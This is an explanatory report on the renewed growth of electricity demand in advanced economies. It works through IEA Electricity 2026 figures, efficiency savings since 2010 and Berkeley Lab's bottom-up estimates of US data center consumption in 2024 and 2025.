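# The Return of Electricity Demand Growth in Advanced Economies: Data Centers and Electrification in the IEA's Electricity 2026

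## What the IEA reported and how to read its figures

Electricity use in richer countries barely rose between the late 2000s and the early 2020s because more efficient equipment and industrial restructuring offset new demand. It is now growing again. The main account of this change is from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris with 32 member countries, including the United States, Japan and most of the European Union. Governments created the agency after the 1973 oil shock, as its executive director, Fatih Birol, recalled in remarks reprinted by Energymagz (2025). It publishes statistics and forecasts for all the major fuels, and an annual report on the world's electricity systems.

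The IEA's *Electricity 2026*, released in February 2026, drew attention to the revival. It reported that advanced economies accounted for almost 20% of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, up from 17% in 2024. The agency expects their share to stay near 20% on average through 2030. In April, the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* repeated the two yearly figures and added that the same countries had accounted for only around 5% of growth over the previous decade.

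The IEA lists data centers, electric vehicles, air conditioners and heat pumps, "among many other sectors", as reasons for the renewed growth. An electric car replaces gasoline with electricity, whereas a data center or an air conditioner usually replaces no fuel. Calculating how much each contributes to the growth depends on some definitions.

### Units and terms

In these statistics, demand means the electricity that homes, businesses, factories and vehicles use over a period. A country's demand is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is one billion kilowatt-hours, and a kilowatt-hour is what a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. World demand in 2025 was 28,199 TWh, including 4,231 TWh in the United States and 2,492 TWh in the European Union.

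Developers usually describe data centers in gigawatts (GW), which measure the rate of electricity use. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh. Real sites use less because they seldom draw their full rated power.

"Advanced economies" is a fixed list made up of the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, plus Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta and Romania. The list includes every EU country, as well as OECD members such as Mexico, Colombia and Türkiye. All other countries, including China, fall under "emerging markets and developing economies". The demand table at the back of *Electricity 2026* has rows for the continents, the United States, the European Union and China, but none for advanced economies, so readers have to calculate the group's growth in TWh from the percentages.

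The IEA's "buildings sector" covers homes and commercial premises, including data centers. The agency expects the sector to account for 49% of the growth in world electricity demand between 2025 and 2030, but the share from households alone is much smaller.

In discussions of data center demand, a "large load" is a single customer big enough to need its own grid study before it connects. Data centers are the best-known large loads, but chip and battery factories also qualify, so a long queue of large loads may include many projects that aren't data centers. Most figures for data center consumption are "bottom-up estimates", which analysts calculate from counts of equipment and its power draw, because few countries meter data centers as a separate class. Figures for total national demand are much more reliable, so data centers' share of growth is often an estimate divided by something close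 to a measurement.

### Three sources of growth and one subtraction

Growth in electricity use can come from data centers, from electrification or from neither. Electrification means electricity replacing a fuel in an existing use, as when a heat pump takes over from a gas boiler or an electric furnace from one that burns coal. "Other growth" is the remainder: more air conditioning, more appliances, new factories. Efficiency works against all three. When a shop swaps old lamps for LEDs its consumption falls, and the statistics record only what is left after such savings:

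net growth = data centers + electrification + other growth − efficiency savings

Every percentage that follows depends on whether efficiency savings have been subtracted from the total. In an invented country, data centers add 40 TWh, electrification adds 30 and other growth adds 60, while efficiency removes 30, so net growth is 100 TWh. Data centers account for 40% of net growth but only 31% of the 130 TWh of gross additions. Both figures are correct, but the three sources' shares of net growth add up to 130%, and a source's share can be larger simply because efficiency savings elsewhere were larger.

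The IEA's charts break demand down by sector and end use, so their categories match this three-way division of growth only roughly.

| IEA category | Where it belongs | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Data centers | The IEA includes them in buildings |
| Transport | Mostly electrification | Some railways already ran on electricity |
| Heat pumps | Mostly electrification | A heat pump that replaces an electric heater saves electricity |
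| Cooling | Other growth | Rises and falls with summer temperatures |
| Rest of buildings | Mostly other growth | Efficiency savings pull the figure down |
| Industry | Part electrification, part other growth | The charts give a single figure for both |

The chart's industry category combines electrification with other growth in demand. It includes both steelmakers that switch from coal to electric furnaces and new semiconductor plants, which add demand without replacing another fuel. Splitting total growth between electrification and other causes therefore requires a judgment about how much of industry's growth is electrification, because the published categories don't separate the two.

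The IEA uses the word "electrification" more loosely. The web version of its demand chapter, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, attributes the resurgence to artificial intelligence, data centers, advanced manufacturing and the "electrification of everything". The phrase is not defined there and could cover nearly any new use of electricity. A later passage about China defines electrification as electricity's share of total final consumption, which is all the energy that reaches end users in any form. The IEA expects that share to rise worldwide from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030.

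Electricity's share of final energy use is a reasonable measure of how far an economy runs on electricity, but a poor guide to whether electricity is replacing fuels. Suppose a country uses 100 units of final energy, 21 of them electric. If new data centers add 2 units of electricity, the share rises to 22.5% (23 out of 102), even though gas use has not fallen. If the 2 units instead power heat pumps that displace 6 units of gas, the share rises to 24% (23 out of 96). Only the second case is electrification in the narrow sense of electricity replacing fuels.

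### Share of growth

The headline figures are shares of growth, and the formula is short:

share of growth = (increase in one use or group) ÷ (increase in the total over the same period)

The share of growth is easily confused with the growth rate and the share of total consumption, and a headline could accurately use any of the three. According to the IEA, electricity consumption by the world's data centers rose by around 17% in 2025. That rise was 70 TWh out of a world increase of around 800 TWh, so data centers accounted for about 9% of growth. A 17% rise that equals 70 TWh implies that data centers used some 480 TWh in total, which was under 2% of all electricity consumption.

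*Electricity 2026* gives world electricity demand as 26,239 TWh in 2023, 27,391 TWh in 2024 and 28,199 TWh in 2025, which means it rose by 1,152 TWh in 2024 and 808 TWh in 2025. The advanced economies' shares of that growth, 17% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, come to about 196 TWh and 162 TWh. China's row in the same table provides a check on this method, because its increases work out to 52% and 58% of the world's, the same shares the IEA reports. The other emerging economies account for the rest of the growth.

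| Increase in demand, TWh (share of world growth) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 196 (17%) | 162 (20%) |
| China | 597 (52%) | 469 (58%) |
| Other emerging economies | 359 (31%) | 177 (22%) |
| World | 1,152 | 808 |

The advanced economies' share of global demand growth rose even though their own increase in demand fell by about 34 TWh. "Almost 20%" may mean 19%, in which case their 2025 increase is nearer 154 TWh and the fall is somewhat larger. China's share also rose, although its increase was smaller than the year before. Both shares rose because growth in the remaining emerging economies halved.

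Weather caused much of that halving. Degree days measure the need for heating or cooling by adding up how far each day's average temperature is below or above a reference temperature. If the reference is 18°C, a day that averages 25°C counts as 7 cooling degree days and one that averages 8°C counts as 10 heating degree days. India had over 7% fewer cooling degree days in 2025 than in 2024 because the monsoon arrived early. Air conditioners and irrigation pumps ran less, and Indian demand grew by 1.4% after four years of growth above 6%. In Southeast Asia, growth dropped from 8.6% to around 3%.

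The IEA's forecast for India suggests that the country uses more than 1,500 TWh a year. If India's demand had grown by 6% in 2025, the global increase would have been roughly 70 TWh larger, and the advanced economies' 162 TWh would have been a little over 18% of it. Rain in India may therefore explain about half of the rise in the advanced economies' share of global growth from 17% to 20%.

The IEA wrote that the shift to growth "became apparent in 2025", but electricity demand in advanced economies rose by more TWh in 2024, a year of intense heat waves in many regions. This is a reason not to read much into the one-year change.

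The evidence for the revival itself is stronger. World demand rose by an average of about 700 TWh a year over the past decade, and advanced economies accounted for around 5% of that, or 35 TWh a year. In 2025 they added 162 TWh, more than four times as much, and the monsoon does not affect this comparison. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* puts their growth rate at 1.6%, which also points to a revival. If 162 TWh is 1.6%, these countries used about 10,100 TWh in 2024. The United States and the European Union used 6,611 TWh of that, which leaves a plausible 3,500 TWh or so for Japan, Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom and the rest.

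The forecast also needs to be converted from percentages to TWh. The IEA expects world demand to grow by 5,395 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or nearly 1,080 TWh a year. The advanced economies' share of that growth stays near 20%, which is about 216 TWh a year, a third more than they added in 2025.

### What the figures include

All these totals are for net electricity demand, which excludes the electricity power plants use to run their own pumps, fans and coal mills. Power plants worldwide generated 32,001 TWh in 2025, about 3,800 TWh more than net demand. The plants' own use explains part of the gap, and losses in the wires presumably explain most of the rest. Data centers therefore account for a smaller share of generation than of net demand.

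Net demand is also a new convention. In the notes to its tables, the IEA attributes differences from earlier editions to this change of definition and to ordinary revisions. The IEA's *Global electricity demand on course to expand robustly in 2025 and 2026* (2025), published in July, put US demand growth in 2024 at 2.1%. Seven months later the figure was 2.8%. On US demand of about 4,000 TWh, the difference is close to 30 TWh, more than the European Union added in 2025. The EU's growth rate for 2024 stayed at 1.6% in both editions, so no single correction factor will convert old figures into new ones.

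Data for 2025 are preliminary. The report came out only weeks after the year ended, when the IEA still had incomplete data for some countries (for Kenya, it had data through November). By July 2026, the IEA had raised its figure for world demand in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh (*Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, 2026). The growth rate stayed at 3%, which suggests that the figure for 2024 was also raised. Because growth is a small difference between two large numbers, both have to come from the same edition. Subtracting the February figure for 2024 from the July figure for 2025 would give an increase of about 1,200 TWh, about 50% more than the true one.

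Figures for 2026 to 2030 are forecasts of what the agency thinks will happen, so later data can show them to be wrong. The agency gives one path for each country, without a range around it. Its better-known annual publication, the *World Energy Outlook*, instead sets out several scenarios, as Evans (2026) explains in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*. Two of the main scenarios describe what would happen under different assumptions about government policy, and the third describes what it would take to limit global warming to 1.5°C by 2100.

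The IEA's short-term forecasting record is fair, but its errors can be large enough to matter when studying growth in advanced economies. In July 2025, halfway through the year, the IEA's *Global electricity demand to keep growing robustly through 2026 despite economic headwinds* (2025) forecast that world demand would grow by 3.3% that year. The figure reported the following February was 3.0%. The comparison is rough because the definition changed between the two reports, but 0.3% of world demand is about 80 TWh, half of what the advanced economies added.

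The IEA published its forecast to 2030 in February 2026, before the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz cut off nearly a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and drove up electricity prices in Europe and Japan. In July the agency still expected world electricity demand to grow by 3.6% in 2026, the same rate it had forecast in February as the average to 2030. It expected demand to grow by about 2% in 2026 in both the United States and the European Union.

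## Why demand stood still for fifteen years

A country's electricity use equals the size of its economy multiplied by its electricity intensity, which is the electricity used for each dollar of output. For small yearly changes, the growth rates add:

growth in electricity use ≈ economic growth + change in electricity intensity

If the economy grows by 2% a year and intensity falls by 2%, electricity use stays flat. Something close to this happened in advanced economies after the late 2000s. Intensity can fall because people get the same light, cooling or motion from less electricity (efficiency), or because the economy shifts toward goods and services that need less of it (restructuring). *Electricity 2026* gives no figures for either cause, but older IEA work does.

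### What efficiency saved

Electricity demand in advanced economies grew by 0.3% a year after 2010 and would have grown by 1.6% a year without efficiency improvements, according to the IEA's *The mysterious case of disappearing electricity demand* (2019). Efficiency measures introduced since 2000 saved almost 1,800 TWh in 2017, about 20% of these countries' electricity use. Electricity use for heating and transport rose by 350 TWh between 2000 and 2017, so efficiency removed about five times as much demand as electrification added.

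Much of the saving came from minimum efficiency standards, which limit how much electricity new appliances can use. Because the standards apply only to new appliances, the savings build up over many years as old ones wear out. Standards cover 98% of refrigerators in advanced economies, and refrigerators there now use much less electricity in total than at their peak in 2009.

Electricity use for lighting has also declined. A 9-watt LED gives about as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb, so replacing a bulb that burns three hours a day saves about 56 kWh a year. The LED uses only about 10 kWh a year, so later improvements to the lamp can save far less.

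Industrial efficiency was the largest single contributor to the slowdown in demand growth, accounting for over 40% of it according to the IEA. Efficiency improved mostly because of strict standards for the electric motors that drive pumps, fans and compressors.

Nadel and Young (2014), of the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy, a nonprofit that promotes efficiency, made a similar calculation for the United States in *Why Is Electricity Use No Longer Growing?* US electricity sales peaked in 2007 and then fell by 0.37% a year to 2012. Over those five years, appliance and equipment standards saved about 0.6% of sales a year, utilities' efficiency programs 0.4% and building codes 0.2%.

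| Yearly rate | Advanced economies, 2010–2017 | United States, 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual growth | 0.3% | −0.4% |
| Efficiency savings | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Growth without the savings | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The two estimates of savings are close, but both compare actual consumption with a calculation of what it would otherwise have been, because unused electricity can't be metered. The building-code figure is especially uncertain. Nadel and Young started with another study's estimate of 0.1% for residential codes and doubled it because, in their experience, commercial codes save at least as much. They also acknowledge that actual savings may be smaller than expected, for instance because people use efficient equipment more.

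The recession of 2008 and 2009 alone does not explain the decline in electricity sales. Sales dropped sharply in those years and recovered in 2010, but then drifted down again while the economy grew. Nadel and Young tested several explanations at once with a regression on yearly data from 1993 to 2012. For homes and commercial buildings, efficiency came out as the largest cause of the decline after 2007, followed by warmer winters. For industry, the effect of efficiency was not statistically significant. Nadel and Young call the analysis preliminary, and twenty yearly observations are very few for five explanatory variables, some of which were correlated.

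Nadel and Young's weak result for industry seems at odds with the IEA's finding that industry contributed most. The two analyses cover different countries and use different methods, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but industrial savings are the least certain part of the explanation. However, American manufacturing output rose by 14.5% between 2010 and 2012, while industrial electricity use rose by only 1.5%. One of their colleagues suggested that efficient plants had expanded after the recession while inefficient ones cut back. If so, the change could be described as either efficiency or restructuring.

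### Heavy industry

Restructuring is clearest in metals. Making a tonne of aluminum takes roughly 14,000 kWh, more than an average American uses in a year, so the location of smelters affects national electricity demand a good deal. Advanced economies made around 60% of the world's aluminum in 2000 and 25% in 2017, according to the IEA. Their share of steel production fell from 60% to 30%. Over the same period, heavy industry's share of their industrial electricity use fell from 53% to less than 45%.

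Less steelmaking moved abroad than the production shares suggest. World steel output roughly doubled between 2000 and 2017, so 30% of the later total was about as many tonnes as 60% of the earlier one. Steelmaking in advanced economies as a whole had stopped growing, and companies built the new mills elsewhere, mainly in China. Some countries lost plants outright, but for the group, restructuring mostly meant that an industry that had once increased electricity demand no longer did.

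It is hard to say how much restructuring affected total demand. The IEA's 1.6% estimate is for growth with restructuring but without efficiency gains, so growth without either would presumably have been higher. The agency also mentions that most households already owned a refrigerator, a washing machine and a television. A family's first refrigerator adds to demand, but a replacement usually uses less electricity than the old one.

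### Use per person

Population growth offset part of the decline in electricity use per person. Between 2007 and 2012, total US sales fell by 0.37% a year, but use per person fell by 1.2% a year. Consumption per person peaked at 13,700 kWh in the US in 2005 and at 6,410 kWh in the EU in 2008. The IEA says it has been declining in both since around 2009.

The IEA expects electricity consumption per person in the United States to pass its old peak by 2030. It expects the European Union to pass its peak too but gives no separate year, and its forecast ends in 2030. The IEA's other figures make a new EU record look doubtful. Adding forecast growth to 2025 demand gives about 4,650 TWh for the United States in 2030 and 2,790 TWh for the European Union. At today's populations of roughly 340 million and 450 million, that is about 13,700 kWh per American, level with the old US peak, and 6,200 kWh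 per European, 3% below the old EU peak. The per-person series may use a broader measure of consumption than net demand, which would explain the mismatch. Either way, new records are more likely at the very end of the decade than earlier.

### Data centers in the 2010s

Data center electricity use also hardly grew during the 2010s, even though video streaming, smartphones and cloud computing all spread and several widely cited forecasts had predicted a steep rise. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* that the world total rose 6%, from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018.

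These are bottom-up estimates. As Shehabi, Smith and colleagues explain in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2024), analysts work out from shipments and typical lifetimes how many servers, storage drives and network devices are running, and scale up the equipment's electricity use for cooling and other overheads:

data center electricity = PUE × total of (devices × average power × hours)

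PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.6 means that cooling, lighting and power losses add 60% to the equipment's energy use. The lowest possible value is 1.

Computing output rose far faster than electricity use. Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, a summary by one of the study's co-authors, lists the main changes:

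| World's data centers | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) | 6.5 times as many |
| Internet traffic | 11 times as much |
| Storage capacity | 26 times as much |
| Physical servers | 30% more |
| PUE | 25% lower |
| Storage energy per terabyte | almost 90% lower |
| Electricity use | 6% higher |

Energy use per compute instance therefore fell by about 20% a year. There were 6.5 times as many instances but only 1.3 times as many servers, so each server ran, on average, five times as many instances.

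Packing more work onto each server saves electricity because an idle server still draws a lot of power. In the model of Shehabi and colleagues, a typical two-processor server in 2014 drew 365 watts at full load and 186 watts when idle. In a company's own server room, it ran at 11% of capacity on average and drew about 206 watts. In the huge "hyperscale" data centers that cloud companies run, it averaged 45% and drew about 267 watts. The cloud company's server did about four times the work for 30% more electricity, before counting the savings from more efficient cooling.

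The United States followed the same course. Koomey's *Surprise!* quotes a 2016 government-funded study, which estimated that US data center electricity use rose by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by only 4% from 2010 to 2014, when it reached 70 TWh. Shehabi and colleagues later revised the 2014 figure to about 60 TWh, partly because the earlier study had assumed that the most powerful servers would need ever more electricity. That revision is several times larger than the estimated growth from 2010 to 2014, so the method can show only that use was roughly flat.

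The flat period ended in 2017, when US data center electricity use began to rise. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that it had reached 192 TWh by 2024. Masanet and colleagues had warned that the available efficiency gains could offset only the next doubling of computing demand after 2018, and only if companies and governments kept working to improve efficiency. Demand doubled about every three years in the 2010s, so at that pace, by their figures, the offset could have run out around 2021.

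Some of the gains have slowed since then. Companies in the United States have nearly finished moving out of their own server rooms, which accounted for over 60% of server electricity in 2014 and nearly 10% in 2023. Idle power may also be close to its minimum. Shehabi and colleagues assumed that it had fallen to 36% of maximum power by 2023 and would keep falling, but in a database of especially efficient servers it has stayed at 20–25% in recent years or even risen. *Beyond PUE* (2023), from Uptime Institute, a firm that advises data center operators, likewise found that idle power had increased steadily as processors became more efficient at full load.

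Progress on cooling is harder to judge. The industry's average PUE stayed between 1.55 and 1.59 for several years after 2020, according to Uptime Institute's *Global PUEs*, and had fallen slightly to 1.52 in its *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The many older sites in the survey keep the average high, while large new sites routinely report 1.3 or less, so an average that gave big sites more weight would be lower. But a site already at 1.3 could cut its electricity use by at most 23%, even if it eliminated all the energy used for cooling and all other losses.

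Slower efficiency gains only partly explain why data centers' electricity use rose so sharply. US server shipments held at around 3 million a year until 2016, then more than doubled by 2022, and many of the new servers contained power-hungry AI chips. In Shehabi and colleagues' model, servers that train AI models are already busy about 80% of the time, so there is little idle capacity to fill. But AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the electricity use of ordinary servers in the United States also doubled between 2014 and 2023, to nearly 60 TWh. Operators can also still make some savings. In a sample of 300 data centers, the Uptime Institute found that equipment more than five years old used 66% of the computing electricity but supplied only 7% of the computing capacity.

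### Whether the savings are running down

Total electricity demand stagnated, but demand in individual countries and for particular uses changed considerably. From 2010 to 2017, demand fell in 18 of the IEA's 30 member countries. Refrigerators and lamps used less electricity, while electric heating used more. Growth can therefore return because new uses appear or because the savings shrink. The IEA's explanation of the revival focuses on new uses.

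The savings were large enough for the second possibility to matter. Demand in advanced economies grew by 1.6% in 2025, the same rate the IEA had calculated for the 2010s without efficiency gains. In principle, growth could have reached that rate without any new uses of electricity if the savings had stopped, or with the savings intact if gross additions had risen from 1.6% to 2.9% a year. Savings of 1.3% on demand of about 10,000 TWh come to 130 TWh a year, and the 2025 increase was 127 TWh above the average of the past decade. The match is probably a coincidence, and the older figures use a slightly different definition of demand. But if the savings had halved, that alone would account for about half of the acceleration.

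Some savings have probably shrunk. A household can replace an incandescent bulb with an LED only once, and an appliance standard stops producing new savings once the last old model is gone, unless the government tightens it. Restructuring also has limits, because an industry that has already shrunk has less demand left to lose. Temporary losses, such as the fall in European industrial demand during the energy crisis of 2022–2023, eventually end.

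Old motors and air conditioners still wear out, and their replacements are usually more efficient. In 2019 the IEA expected efficiency to keep restraining demand, with growth in advanced economies averaging only 0.7% a year to 2040. Growth in 2025 was more than twice that. The gap could mean that the agency expected too much from efficiency or too little from new uses, but one year is a poor test of a two-decade average.

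The published decompositions can't answer this question because Nadel and Young's ends in 2012 and the IEA's in 2017, well before the revival. The same calculation would be needed for the years since 2020. Data centers are the best-documented case of savings that no longer keep up, but they account for a small part of total demand, and the same may not be true of other equipment, such as refrigerators.

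Shares of growth don't show why demand started growing again either. Suppose new uses add 130 TWh to a country's demand each year, including 40 TWh from data centers, and efficiency saves 130 TWh, so demand is flat. If the savings then fall to 30 TWh a year, demand grows by 100 TWh a year, and data centers account for 40% of the growth even though they add the same 40 TWh a year as before.

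## The United States in 2024 and 2025

The United States accounted for more than half of the growth in advanced economies' electricity demand in both 2024 and 2025. The IEA puts US demand at 4,029 TWh in 2023, 4,142 TWh in 2024 and 4,231 TWh in 2025. Demand rose by 113 TWh (2.8%) in 2024 and 89 TWh (2.1%) in 2025, or 58% and 55% of advanced economies' total growth.

Growth looks slower in 2025 mainly because 2024 was a leap year. The extra day added about 11 TWh to 2024, which raised growth that year and lowered it in 2025. Without it, demand would have grown by about 102 TWh in 2024 and 100 TWh in 2025.

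### Homes, businesses and industry

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, collects monthly sales figures from utilities. The table shows the yearly increases reported in the agency's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026).

| Increase in sales, TWh | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Residential | 32.8 | 32.1 |
| Commercial | 42.8 | 42.5 |
| Industrial | 25.3 | 7.6 |
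| Transportation | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All sales | 101.1 | 82.6 |

Sales leave out most of the electricity that factories, and homes with solar panels, generate for their own use. This is probably why sales grew a little less than the IEA's totals.

The transportation row covers only trains, trolleys and similar systems, according to EIA's *Historical State Data* (2026). Electricity used to charge a car at home counts as residential sales. Most data centers are commercial customers, along with offices, shops, hospitals and schools. The table's 2025 figures are preliminary and date from August 2026. EIA released final figures in October. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026), a news item from that week, still gave growth of 2.9% for commercial sales and 0.7% for industrial sales.

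Homes bought 33 TWh more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. The IEA cites a hotter summer, but the low starting point in 2023 matters as much. Sales to homes had dropped by 59 TWh that year, probably because of mild weather, and the 2024 increase reversed just over half of that drop. Total electricity sales in 2024 were only 48 TWh higher than in 2022, or growth of 0.6% a year.

Cold weather raised US electricity demand in 2025, when the IEA counted nearly 10% more heating degree days than in 2024. In EIA's monthly figures, sales to homes from January to March were 29 TWh higher than a year earlier, which is 90% of the full-year increase in those sales. From May to September they were 7 TWh lower than a year earlier.

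Electricity sales to industry grew in 2024 but barely grew in 2025. The increase was about 18 TWh smaller in 2025, which accounts for almost all of the slowdown in total sales growth. The leap day in 2024 explains some of this, but industrial growth would have halved even without it.

*Electricity 2026* attributes "over 70%" of the growth in both 2024 and 2025 to buildings, including data centers, while the IEA's later review of 2025 puts their share that year at 80%. The two figures are technically consistent, but on an increase of 89 TWh, 70% is 62 TWh and 80% is 71 TWh. Residential and commercial sales reported by the EIA rose by a combined 75 TWh, or 90% of the growth in sales, but they include electric car charging, which the IEA counts as transport.

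These figures put a rough limit on how much electric vehicles contributed to the growth. If buildings accounted for 80% of it, 18 TWh is left for everything else. Industrial sales take up about 8 TWh of that, which leaves at most about 10 TWh for vehicles, and some of that may instead be electricity that factories generated themselves. If buildings accounted for 70%, the limit is about 19 TWh.

Neither agency gives a figure for heat pumps. In electricity sales data, a new heat pump and an old electric heater that runs longer in a cold month both appear as higher winter use.

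### Half of the growth

The IEA attributes around half of the 2025 increase, or about 45 TWh, to data centers. Data center demand worldwide grew by 70 TWh that year, so nearly two-thirds of that growth would have been in the United States.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research center in California, has made the most detailed estimates of American data centers' electricity use. In its June 2026 update, Smith and colleagues estimate that this use grew by 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. Based on their figure of 192 TWh for 2024, it rose by about 24 TWh in 2024 and 42 TWh in 2025.

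| United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in data center use, TWh | 24 | 42 |
| Increase in total demand, TWh | 113 | 89 |
| Data centers' share of growth | 21% | 47% |

By this estimate, data centers accounted for a fifth of demand growth in 2024. Their share more than doubled in 2025, partly because they added more demand and partly because everything else added less. If total demand had grown by 113 TWh in 2025, as it did in 2024, the 42 TWh added by data centers would have been 37% of the growth.

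The IEA's 45 TWh and Berkeley Lab's 42 TWh are close, but they are not independent. Both organizations make bottom-up estimates, and Smith and colleagues describe the method of an earlier IEA study of data centers as broadly consistent with their own. The two figures could therefore agree but both be wrong if, for instance, both organizations miscounted AI chips.

Utility sales are a better check because they are metered. Commercial sales rose by 42.5 TWh in 2025, almost exactly Berkeley Lab's figure for data centers. So if all data centers are commercial customers, sales to the rest of the commercial sector did not grow. That is possible, because 2025 was a day shorter than 2024 and shops and offices were still replacing old lamps and air conditioners. But if sales to the rest of the sector had grown by just 1%, or about 13 TWh, data centers would account for only about 30 TWh, a third of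 the growth in national demand.

The same subtraction for 2024 leaves growth of 19 TWh, or about 1.5%, in the rest of the commercial sector. The hot summer and the leap day make that plausible too. The sales figures are therefore consistent with a share of "half" in 2025, but also with a somewhat lower one.

### Estimating use without meters

No one meters the total electricity use of American data centers. Utility records show how much electricity a customer bought but not always what the customer used it for, and a company's server room usually shares a meter with the offices around it. Very few companies publish the electricity use of their data centers. Ireland is unusual in publishing metered totals.

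Analysts therefore rely on bottom-up estimates. Shehabi and colleagues used a four-step method in Berkeley Lab's December 2024 study, and Smith and colleagues updated the method.

**Counting the servers.** Berkeley Lab buys data on server shipments from IDC, a market research firm, and assumes that each type of server runs for a fixed number of years:

servers in use = last year's servers in use + new shipments − servers reaching the end of their life

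In the update, servers with AI chips last 5 years and most others 5.7 years. That gives 30.9 million servers in use in 2024, of which 4.2 million had AI chips.

**Estimating their power draw.** A server's rated power, listed on its specification sheet, is the most it could draw if every component ran at full load at once. Servers rarely reach it. A common AI server with eight Nvidia H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kW, but in tests it averaged around three-quarters of that while training AI models. Because not every job is so demanding, Shehabi and colleagues assumed that a server draws 70% of its rated power during typical work and 20% when idle.

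The choice is harder for ordinary servers. Industry analysts told Berkeley Lab that a typical new two-processor server could draw 1,000 watts or more at full load in 2023. The estimate was 750 watts from one public database of test results and 600 from another. Shehabi and colleagues chose 600 because the servers in that database had about as many processor cores as the ones companies were buying. Using 1,000 watts instead would have raised their estimate of these servers' electricity use by two-thirds.

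**Estimating how hard they work.** Average power depends on how much of the time a server is busy:

average power = busy share × operating power + idle share × idle power

An H100 server draws 7.1 kW when operating and 2.0 kW when idle, so one that trains AI models 80% of the time averages 6.1 kW.

Far less is known about inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests. Berkeley Lab assumed in its 2024 study that inference servers were busy 40% of the time. Industry experts later told the lab that this was much too high, because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and many sit idle the rest of the day. The update uses lower rates that reach only 20% by 2030. The H100 server averages 4.1 kW at 40% and 3.1 kW at 20%, about a quarter less.

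Some of the same experts thought that idle servers draw more power than the model assumes, since operators keep them ready to respond quickly. If the server is busy 30% of the time and idles at 30% of rated power, its average rises back to 4.3 kW. Almost no measurements from commercial AI data centers exist to settle the matter.

The last step adds storage and network devices, then multiplies the total by PUE to account for cooling and other overheads. Berkeley Lab calculates PUE with a physical model of cooling systems and weather data from 965 stations. In 2024, the average was 1.45 for all data centers and 1.145 for sites with AI equipment. With that AI-site overhead, the H100 training server uses about 61,000 kWh a year, as much as six American homes.

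The cooling model assumes that equipment works as designed. Shehabi and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely true, giving the example of air conditioners in the same room that "fight" each other, some adding moisture to the air while others remove it. The estimates of overhead are therefore probably too low.

Several other assumptions raise the estimate. IDC has only worldwide figures for custom AI chips, such as those Google and Amazon design for themselves, and Berkeley Lab counts all of these chips as being in the United States, though some surely run abroad. They made up 27% of the AI chips shipped in 2024. The model also assumes servers start running as soon as they ship, so chips stored while waiting for a power connection would inflate the estimate.

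### Berkeley Lab's results

| US data center use, TWh | December 2024 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 76 | |
| 2023 | 176 | about 168 |
| 2024 | | 192 |
| 2025 | | about 234 |
| 2028 | 325–580 | 464 |

US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity consumption. Servers used nearly 100 TWh of this, storage 16 TWh and network equipment a few TWh, while cooling and other overheads accounted for about 30% of the total. AI servers used just over 40 TWh before overheads, up from less than 2 TWh in 2017.

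The 2028 range is wide because Shehabi and colleagues combined several uncertainties. At the low end, AI chip shipments return to the slower growth that analysts had expected in 2023, busy servers draw 60% of their rated power, and cooling is 10% more efficient than in the central estimate. At the high end, shipments follow the newer, higher forecast, busy servers draw 80%, and cooling is 10% less efficient. The range runs from 6.7% to 12.0% of expected US electricity use that year.

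The update lowered the estimate for 2023 because IDC had reduced its count of AI chips shipped and inference servers turned out to be less heavily used. Its figure for 2024 is at the bottom of the range in the earlier study, while its central forecast for 2028 is near the middle. Subtracting the old figure for 2023 from the new one for 2024 would give an increase of only 16 TWh instead of 24 TWh.

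The 2025 estimate is partly a forecast because IDC's shipment data covered only the first three quarters. Each percentage point of error in the 22% growth rate changes data centers' estimated share of national growth by about two percentage points.

Other estimates for 2025 are hard to reconcile with it. *Which States Are Seeing the Fastest Growth in Commercial and Industrial Electricity*, an analysis by the software company Journyx, cites an EIA estimate that servers accounted for 7% of commercial electricity use in 2025. That is about 105 TWh, or some 185 TWh if storage, networks and cooling are added in the same proportions as in Berkeley Lab's results for 2023. *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand*, a news article from The Deep Dive, attributes to the IEA a figure of 7% of all US demand, which would be almost 300 TWh. That figure deserves some caution because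 it is secondhand and far above Berkeley Lab's.

### Growth by state

The growth is largely concentrated in states with many data centers, as we would expect if data centers caused much of it. However, the best state comparisons cover longer periods than 2024 and 2025.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. Its commercial electricity sales rose by nearly 30 TWh between 2019 and 2025, according to EIA's *Commercial electricity sales have soared in Virginia, driven by data centers* (2026). That is 23% of the national increase in commercial sales, though the state has less than 3% of the U.S. population. EIA attributes most of the rise to data centers and some to electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings.

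Peak demand in Virginia suggests that data centers aren't the whole explanation. An extra 30 TWh a year is an average of 3.4 GW. In the part of the grid that covers the state, the summer peak rose by not much more than that between 2019 and 2025, about 4.5 GW, but the winter peak rose by about 7.9 GW over six winters. Data centers use power at a fairly steady rate all year, so much of the additional winter demand must have come from something else, most likely electric heating and colder weather.

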